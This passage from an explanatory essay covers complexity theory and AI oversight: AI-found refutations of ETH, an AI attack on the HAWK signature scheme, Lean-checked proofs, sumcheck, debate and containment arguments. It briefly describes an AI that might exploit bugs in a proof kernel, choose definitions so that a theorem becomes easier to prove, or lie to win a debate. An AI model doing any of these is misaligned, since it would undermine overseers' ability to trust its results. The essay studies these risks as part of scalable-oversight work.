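steps, where the O stands for an unstated constant factor in the exponent. If that constant were 1, with natural logarithms, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million variables, 0.36n for 10^100 variables and 0.07n for 10^10,000. The multiple of n shrinks very slowly, but it eventually falls below any fixed c, so ETH is false. The same bound holds for k-SAT with any fixed k, so SETH is false too.

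Tables can replace a search. For example, suppose we want to count the assignments that satisfy both "x or y" and "y or z". Instead of trying all eight assignments, we can make a table for each condition that lists, for each value of y, how many values of the other variable satisfy it. Both tables contain 2 for y true and 1 for y false. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 assignments that satisfy both conditions.

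For a large formula, one can sort the conditions into K groups and make a table for each group. Two tables have a link between them if their groups share variables, and their entries count together only if they agree about those variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, writes the quantity to compute as

Z = the sum, over all settings of the links, of W_1 × W_2 × … × W_K,

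where W_a is the entry that table a has for the setting of its own links. Contracting the network means combining the tables until only the number Z is left.

In a hard formula, nearly every group shares variables with nearly every other, so combining two tables tends to produce a much bigger one. If the links between tables carry S bits in total, trying every setting takes 2^S steps. Merging the tables two at a time in the best order still takes about 2^(4S/9) steps when there are many tables.

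Anthropic's algorithm improves on this by rewriting the tests for agreement as sums. Suppose that two tables hold copies a and b of one shared bit, each 0 or 1. The expression

(1 + (−1)^a × (−1)^b) / 2

equals 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they don't. It has two terms, and within each term the tables no longer depend on each other, since one factor involves only a and the other only b. This simple identity saves nothing by itself, because applying it to all S bits produces 2^S terms. The algorithm uses more elaborate identities that handle many links together, so that each term has its own cheap order of merging. It merges groups of tables term by term and then repeats the process on the merged network.

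Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables, K, and divides the running-time exponent per bit by √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which gives the √log n in the running time. The log log n comes from a preliminary step that splits a general formula into many formulas with fewer conditions per variable.

OpenAI's paper also has a table method in an appendix, but its main text uses a different one. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains it with the same two conditions, treating true as 1 and false as 0 and replacing y in the second condition with the blend (1 − T)y + Tz. The solution count then becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second condition contains only z, so the formula splits into independent parts with 3 × 1 = 3 solutions. The slope at T = 1 is −2, so extending the line back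 to T = 0 gives the true count of 5. For larger formulas, the line becomes a polynomial curve, which the algorithm reconstructs from points where the formula nearly splits.

### Checks and simpler proofs

OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic also formalized its result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim, so Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, examined OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses a subexponential bound. OpenAI also arranged for the proof to be studied by Ryan Williams and by Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis.

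Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler but slower versions. As the consultant John D. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Kintali gives an algorithm for every ε > 0 that takes 2^(εn) steps times a polynomial, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. In a statement on AI use that Cook quotes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), they credit the main ideas to themselves but say that they used ChatGPT extensively.

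Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) extend the result in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*. If a multitape Turing machine can check a certificate in t steps, trying every certificate takes about 2^t steps, but they prove that 2^(O(t/√log t)) steps are enough to determine whether any certificate would pass.

Their theorem doesn't relativize. If the checker can query a random oracle, some of these searches take exponential time. The search is then like looking for a needle in a haystack, because checking one straw doesn't help with the next. A real formula has structure that an algorithm can use, more than the intuition behind ETH allowed for. Lance Fortnow, who co-writes the Computational Complexity blog, uses the same comparison to explain why he believes P ≠ NP, but acknowledges that it isn't a proof.

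### What fell and what stands

| Assumption | What it states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETH | 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c > 0 | False |
| SETH | For every ε > 0, some k-SAT problem takes more than 2^((1 − ε)n) steps | False |
| 3SUM conjecture | For every ε > 0, 3SUM takes more than n^(2 − ε) steps | False |
| SETH for conditions of unlimited length | For every ε > 0, satisfiability takes more than 2^((1 − ε)n) steps, even apart from a polynomial in the number of conditions | Open |
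| Satisfiability Hypothesis | For every ε > 0, 3-SAT takes more than 2^(n^(1 − ε)) steps | Open |
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm | Open |

The new algorithms don't refute the version of SETH for conditions of unlimited length, because they work best with short conditions. Splitting a condition on 100 variables into 98 conditions on three variables each adds 97 variables. If a formula has many long conditions, the extra variables add more running time than the algorithms save.

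Something similar happens with other NP problems. Computational Complexity notes that the refutation doesn't give a faster algorithm for the travelling salesperson problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best algorithm still takes roughly 2^n steps for n cities. Strassle and Subercaseaux's result doesn't help either, because its saving depends on t, the number of steps needed to check a tour, and t is larger than the number of cities.

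A result derived from ETH loses its support but isn't necessarily false. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner and colleagues (the MIT Hardness Group) recover many such results from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. The new algorithms don't threaten this hypothesis, because their exponent is n divided by roughly √log n, which for large n is bigger than n^0.99 or n to any other fixed power below 1.

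The group's method works for any problem that has a suitable reduction from 3-SAT. If a polynomial-time reduction turns formulas of size s into instances of size about s^b, then the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out algorithms that solve instances of size L in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. For finding the shortest tour of n points on a flat map, b is 2, so the hypothesis rules out exponents such as n^0.49 or n^0.499. This is nearly the same as the bound from ETH, which rules out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n.

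The Satisfiability Hypothesis is worse than ETH at separating exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. Suppose that k teams have k members each, and the task is to choose one person from each team so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying all k^k combinations is essentially optimal under ETH, but the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps. With 20 teams, k^k is about 10^26 steps and 2^k is about a million. Szeider therefore proposes treating the hardness of this problem as a separate hypothesis. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers other lost results from the standard assumption that no algorithm can find k mutual acquaintances among n people in F(k) × n^d steps with the same d for every k.

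P versus NP is still open. Early in October, Aaronson noted that P ≠ NP was missing from the hundreds of results OpenAI had just released, "surely not for lack of trying". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor machines will prove it in his lifetime. He argues that a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody has a good approach. A commenter replied that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres must once have looked hopeless for the same reason, since a proof had to rule out every possible arrangement. This is a good reply, and after OpenAI's October release, any confident forecast about what AI won't prove looks risky.

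Even a proof that P = NP or that P ≠ NP might change little in practice, because Fortnow notes that neither answer determines how well real solvers work. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he asks what P = NP would let us do, apart from breaking codes, that we can't already do by other methods.

### When the new algorithms start to win

The crossover point of an algorithm is the input size at which its proven running time drops below that of the best earlier method. Majdoddin calculated crossover points for Anthropic's algorithm and then lowered them by improving parts of the algorithm, using Anthropic's models.

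| Algorithm | Inputs | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, as published | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Any 3-SAT formula | About 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables |
| Anthropic's, as published | Formulas with one condition per variable | About 2^33,858 conditions |
| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's improvements | Formulas with one condition per variable | About 2^420 conditions |
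| OpenAI's main method | Any 3-SAT formula | At least 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables |

The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266. The improved crossover point for general formulas, 2^(8.6 × 10^9), has about 2.6 billion decimal digits. Even an input of the smallest size in the table, 2^420, would be far too large for any computer to store.

OpenAI's algorithm behaves the same as exhaustive search at realistic sizes. Szeider worked through its parameters and found that the main method tries every assignment on any formula below the size in the table. The method in the appendix does the same on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and conditions. Both are therefore slower than the 1.307^n method on every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

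Majdoddin also explains why better programming won't close the gap. For a speedup on general 3-SAT formulas, the computation exponent per link bit has to fall to about 1/10,000. Anthropic's exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K, where K is the number of tables, so log K must be at least about 10^8, and the constants in the method push it into the billions. The recursion is a "grid" type, which arranges the tables in rows and columns and merges them accordingly. Majdoddin proves that the exponent of any such algorithm is at least 1/log K (with logarithms to base 2), so none can give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. If the exponent instead fell like 1/√K, 100 million tables would be enough.

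This doesn't rule out a practical subexponential algorithm of another kind. OpenAI's appendix method, for example, is outside the grid class, although Majdoddin estimates that its crossover point would stay near 2^370,000 even with plausible improvements. Fortnow predicts that no version of the refutation will ever beat the SAT solvers engineers use today. That is a guess, but Majdoddin's theorem supports it for the grid class.

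A hypothesis such as ETH can be refuted without practical effect because it makes no claim about inputs of practical size. ETH is only the claim that some positive c exists. If c had been 0.000001, ETH would have been true and still consistent with an algorithm that solves every formula with ten million variables in about 2^10, or 1,024, steps. So even a true ETH would not have guaranteed that any formula of a given size was hard, and refuting it doesn't make any such formula easy. Extra computing power also helps an AI that uses the 1.307^n method as little as it did before October.

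Less famous results can help much more. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) gives a faster algorithm for finding the smallest connected set of points in a network such that every other point is next to one in the set. For a network of n points, it takes about 1.6991^n steps, down from the previous record of 1.8139^n. Both bounds are exponential, so the result doesn't refute any hardness hypothesis. But for 100 points, the new bound is about 690 times smaller, ignoring polynomial factors.

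### HAWK

The HAWK signature scheme shows how much such a change can matter. A digital signature proves who wrote a message, and forging one should be infeasible without the writer's secret key. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to stay secure against quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Human experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding the attack.

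Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that the attack still takes exponential time but roughly halves the number of bits of security. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, that would cut the time at 10^18 steps a second from about 10 trillion years to 18 seconds. (The steps of a real attack may be much slower than this, but not by enough to restore the margin.)

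Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack exposed no one's messages. The attack also doesn't work on Falcon, a related scheme that depends on a different hard problem. But HAWK was well advanced in its evaluation, and according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement. The AI had reduced the computation needed for a specific attack at the key sizes people planned to use, but no general theorem about hardness had changed.

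Anyone who relies on hardness to limit an AI therefore needs to know how much computation the best known attack takes at the actual input size, and how much effort capable AI systems have put into improving it. ETH had survived for 27 years and HAWK for two before an AI found algorithms that refuted ETH and an attack on HAWK, each within days or weeks. But a refutation gives an AI new abilities only if it reduces the computation needed for some task at a size that occurs in practice, which the HAWK attack did and the ETH algorithms did not. The same test applies to methods for checking an AI's work that depend on cryptographic assumptions, though some proof systems need no such assumptions.

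## The view that a weak checker can verify a stronger AI

An overseer can check some answers from any AI, however capable, without relying on an unproved hardness assumption. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how humans or weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones, hope to extend this to as many answers as possible. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* calls for formal guarantees that such supervision works and proofs of where it can't work.

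Certificates let a checker verify only the yes-answers to problems in NP. A checker that can also question the AI, or have a second AI argue against it, can in theory verify answers to every problem in PSPACE.

### Computer-checked proofs

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement, just as a satisfying assignment is for a 3-SAT formula. In Lean, people and AIs write proofs in such detail that every inference follows a fixed rule, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks each inference. The check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, so an AI's proof gets the same check as a person's.

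The largest test of this view so far is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge announced the proof, which he had found with Claude, in a four-page note on 20 November 2026 and released the proof itself only as Lean code. The code has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

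Computers needed about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on 21 November (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics). The statement lists four conditions, all of which the proof meets:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof file.
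3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared the theorem with a separate file that contains only the statement.
4. The proof is valid. Several kernels, which different people wrote in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of these checks on the day of the release and posted the logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The nanoda kernel checked the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and the con-leche kernel took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate compilation and kernel check at the University of Waterloo, also without errors. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic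 and Claude posted a proof of the same theorems, which also passed. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

A kernel with a bug could still accept a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in 2026, in Lean's kernel and in other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who wrote con-leche, has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but an overseer who suspects an AI of hostile aims can't assume it won't try.

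One defence is to run several independently written kernels, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. Another is to use con-leche, which has a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. According to Sutherland's log, the version of con-leche that came with Lean gave no verdict on the Riemann proof because the proof used a kind of definition it didn't support, and Sutherland had to use a newer version. This is a safe way to fail, because it wastes some time but doesn't make the checker useless, as accepting a false proof would.

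### What the kernel leaves to people

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Zero is a natural number in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be worse, because the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

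For the Riemann hypothesis this risk is small. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of it for Mathlib more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. A specialist can compare that with a textbook in minutes.

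Other statements are much longer. Formally stating the Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom Math has a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. He argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That argument is sensible for honest mistakes, but much weaker if the AI that writes the proof can also choose the definitions.

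Readers can also misjudge what someone has checked. Of the 290 theorems from OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed it covered more.

A proof can also be valid without anyone understanding it. Russell Impagliazzo found the first version of OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) completely unreadable, according to a Chinese-language report in China Science Daily (Xu, 2026). The outside experts therefore prepared a clearer version before the release, and OpenAI's team plans a fully human-readable proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen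 statements that it doesn't prove. People can still come to understand a result quickly, as the simpler refutations of ETH showed.

An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true doesn't have to understand its proof. But to check an engineering plan or a policy this way, someone would first have to express "this is a good plan" as a formal statement, and for most plans nobody knows how to do that.

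### Questioning the prover

If an AI reports that a large 3-SAT formula has no satisfying assignment, there may be no short certificate for it to hand over. An interactive proof can settle the matter anyway. The verifier, which has only polynomial time, questions a prover of unlimited power and then accepts or rejects its claim. The protocol must have two properties:

- If the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol can get the verifier to accept.
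- If the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with more than a small probability.

The verifier's questions have to be unpredictable. If the prover could predict them all, it could write down the whole conversation beforehand, and the transcript would be an ordinary certificate. Without randomness, interactive proofs can therefore verify only problems in NP.

The main technique is the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It lets the verifier check the sum of an enormous number of terms without adding them up. A small example has the expression

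g(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2 + x3

and a prover that claims that g adds up to 6 over all eight ways of setting the three variables to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open as X and adds up g over the four settings of the other two. It sends the result, 2X + 2. The verifier checks that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total: 2 + 4 = 6. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and calculates 2 × 5 + 2 = 12. The prover now has to show that g(5, x2, x3) adds up to 12.
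2. The prover leaves the second variable open and sends 10Y + 1. The verifier checks that 1 + 11 = 12, picks 7 at random and gets 71.
3. The prover sends 35 + Z. The verifier checks that 35 + 36 = 71, picks 9 and gets 44.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 7, 9) = 5 × 7 + 9 = 44 for itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 7. It can't send the true line 2X + 2, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. It has to send a different line, and two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 possible values. One attempt at cheating goes like this:

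| Round | Line the prover sends | True line | Verifier's check | Where the lines agree | Verifier's random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 2 | 2X + 2 | 2 + 5 = 7 | X = 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 15Y + 1 | 10Y + 1 | 1 + 16 = 17 | Y = 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 3Z + 1 | Z + 35 | 1 + 4 = 5 | Z = 17 | 9 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but each random choice leaves it with a new false claim to defend. After the third round, it is committed to the claim that g(5, 7, 9) = 28. The verifier computes g(5, 7, 9) itself, gets 44, and rejects the proof.

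The prover can get a false total accepted only if, in some round, the verifier happens to pick a number where the false line agrees with the true one. From then on the prover's claims are true, so it can answer honestly. The chance of such a pick is at most 1/101 in each round, so the chance that the verifier accepts a false total after three rounds is at most 3/101, or about 3%. Ten independent runs reduce this to about 5 in 10^16.

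The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the verifier's first choice. If it knew that the choice would be 5, it could send 58X + 25. Modulo 101, the values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 7, and its value at 5 is the true one, 12.

Sumcheck uses values of the variables other than 0 and 1, where a false line is wrong almost everywhere. A seemingly simpler method would have the prover split the sum into two halves and let the verifier ask about one at random. But a lying prover could put the whole error in one half, and the verifier would pick that half only half the time. After 100 splits, the chance that the verifier was still following the error would be 1 in 2^100.

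### From one sum to PSPACE

A 3-SAT formula becomes a sum of this kind once each condition is an arithmetic expression. For example, "w, or x, or not y" becomes

1 − (1 − w)(1 − x)y,

which equals 0 if the condition fails and 1 if it holds. The product of these expressions equals 1 exactly when an assignment meets all the conditions, so adding it up over all assignments counts the solutions. If the AI reports that there are none, it is claiming that this sum is 0.

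For a formula with 100 variables and 427 conditions, the sum has 2^100 terms, but sumcheck takes only 100 rounds. In each round the prover sends a polynomial instead of a line, because a variable that appears in d conditions can have powers up to d. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d values, and the degrees across all rounds add up to at most 3 × 427 = 1,281. With a prime just above 2^100 in place of 101, the checker accepts a false claim with a probability of at most about 10^−27. The prover sends at most 1,381 numbers, which an ordinary computer could check almost instantly.

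In the same year Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE. Every problem with an interactive proof is also in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can calculate the best possible prover's chance of success by going through the possible conversations one at a time. The class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, is therefore exactly PSPACE. If games of n × n chess must end within a polynomial number of moves, an AI could prove to a weak verifier that White can force a win from a given position without the verifier having to go through every line of play.

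IP = PSPACE does not depend on any unproved assumption. The bound of 3/101 holds against every possible prover, including a superhuman AI, so it would hold even if P equalled NP, and last October's refutations did not affect it. The verifier needs only a source of random numbers that the prover can't predict.

An honest prover that follows the protocol in the obvious way has to add up about 2^100 terms for the 100-variable formula, so it is unclear whether an honest AI could do this much computation. The verifier also needs every condition written out as a formula that it can turn into a polynomial, which it can't do with an oracle such as a person's judgement.

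### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to find the errors. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving et al. say has to be tested separately in each setting.

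Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink an enormous question. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

1. Alice has to divide the total between two halves. She claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the second half, where there are really two.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second range.
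3. Alice claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the second pair.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob challenges the claim about 15.

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5 and awards the debate to Bob. Counting the primes below 2^1,000 by the same procedure takes 1,000 rounds. The judge still only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number for primality, while the best method Irving and colleagues cite for counting those primes directly takes roughly 2^500 steps. The same halving scheme fails when a verifier picks halves at random, but it works here because Bob knows where the error is.

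The theorem about debate replaces the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and uses quantified formulas, in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. A small example is:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z that meets the conditions "x or y", "not y, or z" and "y, or not z".

Alice, who claims the formula is true, picks x. Bob picks y to try to make it false, and Alice then picks z. The judge only checks whether the three values meet the conditions. The last two conditions together require z to equal y. Alice wins by setting x to true and then setting z to the value Bob chose for y. If she had to pick z before Bob picked y, Bob would win by choosing the opposite value, so the formula with its quantifiers in that order is false.

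This game can end in eight ways, and the judge sees only one. With 100 variables there would be 2^100 possible endings, and seeing one would still be enough. If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. So with perfect players, the side that is right wins whichever path the game takes. Similarly, an amateur can find out which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching them play and counting the score at the end, without understanding the moves.

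This also explains why a debater may not change its argument halfway. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob answers that Bali is better. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already refuted her first answer.

The number of turns determines which problems the judge can settle. A judge that answers alone can settle the problems in P. If one AI makes a single statement, the judge can treat it as a certificate, which gives NP. A statement and a reply give Σ2P, which includes NP, and each further turn moves up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. Deciding quantified formulas of any length is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so a polynomial number of turns gives all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare P to training an AI to copy human answers, and NP to training it by rewarding answers that a human can recognize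 as good.

Debate and interactive proofs can thus solve the same class of problems, but they guard against lies differently. In sumcheck, the verifier catches a lie without help, whatever the prover does. A judge in a debate needs neither algebra nor random numbers, but will believe a lie unless the other debater finds and exposes it.

### Other proposals, classified in the same way

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies the same analysis to other ways of training AI under human supervision. It again models the human as a polynomial-time algorithm. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy for the training process under which every optimal model answers correctly.

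| Proposal | How it works | Class it accesses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies what the human does | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before the human | PSPACE |
| Amplification | The model learns to copy a human who can put sub-questions to the model | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modeling | Models help the human to score other models | PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts what the human will conclude, while another offers arguments that would change the prediction | EXP |
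| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters can also question each other | NEXP, which is like NP but with certificates of exponential length |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Questions and answers can refer to other texts of any length | R, every problem that a computer can decide at all |

These are lower bounds, and the one for amplification was soon raised. In the original proof, the human is asked what a Turing machine will answer if it starts with a given tape. The human carries out one step of the machine and asks the model the same question about the resulting tape. If the model is consistent at every step, its first answer must be right. The tape has to fit into the question, which limits the method to polynomial memory. Pointers remove that limit, so amplification with pointers reaches R.

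A commenter found a way to do better without pointers. The human asks what is in cell x at time t instead of copying out the tape. Even if the machine runs for 2^1,000 steps, the numbers x and t have only about 300 digits each. Each answer depends on just a few answers about earlier times, so amplification reaches EXP as well.

R includes problems that would take any computer far longer than the age of the universe to solve, so no real model could come close to this optimum. The table ranks proposals by what the human's feedback could in principle reward correctly, not by what trained models will be able to do. Another commenter found the Turing machine proofs less convincing than the original proof for debate, because no one expects a trained model to work by simulating a machine step by step, whereas narrowing down a disagreement is close to how a debate might lead to the truth.

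"Polynomial time" is also a crude description of what a person can compute. A commenter noted that people can solve a 3-SAT problem with fewer than ten conditions, even though the general problem is NP-complete. They can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P.

### What happens away from the optimum

Every class above P in the table depends on optimal play by models of unlimited power. Hubinger notes that debate reaches only NP if the judge has to verify the answer without assuming optimal play. Irving and colleagues call their own complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that the judge's limited ability need not be the bottleneck.

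In the prime-counting debate, a single mistake can make Bob lose. If he challenges a half where Alice's count is correct, the debate moves away from her lie, and she can win by telling the truth from then on. Suppose that Bob has a 1% chance of making this mistake in each round, independently of the other rounds. He then exposes the lie about 96% of the time in the four-round debate, but only about once in 23,000 times in the 1,000-round one. A debater that rarely makes a mistake on any one move can therefore still fail almost every time in a long debate of this kind.

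Even if optimal play is honest, training might not lead to it. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play, in which an AI trains against copies of itself, should settle at optimal play. They describe a cycle that could prevent this. Both debaters learn to be honest, and since neither lies any more, they forget how to expose lies. One then starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions sometimes prevents such cycles. Irving and colleagues also hope that debaters close to the optimum would still try to be honest and would only miss some arguments, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

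A commenter replying to Hubinger turned the point into a general objection. If PSPACE is larger than P, no machine anyone can build will play these games optimally at every size. The safety arguments are about optimal play, so they don't show that a machine trained this way is safe. Hubinger accepted most of this but didn't think it was necessarily bad for the proposals, because researchers could look for guarantees that also hold when play isn't optimal.

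Some later work does limit the debaters' power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023), for example, the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even when its running time is bounded. The UK AI Security Institute lists this protocol in its agenda, along with the original debate protocol and two other variants, and considers each insufficient in some way.

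## The view that hardness and undecidability rule out reliable oversight

Proof checkers, interactive proofs and debate help an overseer check an answer to a stated question. The overseer may also want an assurance about the AI itself, for example that it will never cause serious harm, whatever anyone asks it to do. Several authors argue that mathematics rules out such an assurance. Some base this on the halting problem, and others on the resources needed to analyse neural networks or to agree about many goals.

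### Deciding whether any program does harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. By containment they mean stopping the machine when it would harm humans and letting it act otherwise. This requires a procedure Harm(R, D) that determines whether program R does harm when it runs on input D. They prove that no such procedure exists:

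1. Take any program T and any input I. Write a program HaltHarm that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
2. T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I.
3. If Harm were always right, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops on I.
4. No algorithm can determine this for every T and I, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is correct and relies on no unproved assumptions. It rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program and every input. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that we may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

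The argument fails when it applies the theorem to one particular superintelligence. The paper assumes that the machine can simulate any program and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. But a program can meet both conditions and still be harmless on every input, because it never uses that operation. To get the contradiction, the machine would have to behave like HaltHarm, running whatever program it is given and doing harm once that program stops. People can also simulate any program with pencil and paper, as Turing observed in a remark the paper quotes, so the same reasoning would imply that supervising a human employee is impossible.

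Other authors read even more into the halting problem. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But an ordinary compiler can determine that a loop that counts to ten will stop. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. This is true in the sense that no algorithm can predict, for every input, what a program that can simulate all others will do, but many specific facts about such a program may still be easy to prove.

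Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate the difficulty. Among the simple Turing machines that have a given number of states and eventually stop, the busy beaver writes the most symbols on its tape. No algorithm can find it for every number of states. When they wrote, the five-state record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 other five-state machines would stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the record. People answered the five-state question even though the general problem is undecidable. But the proof came 35 years after the discovery of the record holder, and an AI is a far more complicated program.

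### Programs built so that someone can check them

A controller can be reliable without being able to tell whether every program is safe. It can run only programs that come with a proof of safety and refuse all others. Checking a formal proof is a decidable problem, so Turing's theorem doesn't rule out such a controller. The theorem does imply that every such controller will refuse some safe programs, and its practical value depends on whether it refuses the useful ones.

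Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply to the impossibility argument in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They represent human values by a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns "true" if output o is acceptable for input i. As with the halting problem, no verifier can determine for an arbitrary AI whether all its outputs would pass. But a developer doesn't have to start with an arbitrary AI. The developer can start with components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This method can produce infinitely many AIs that provably have them.

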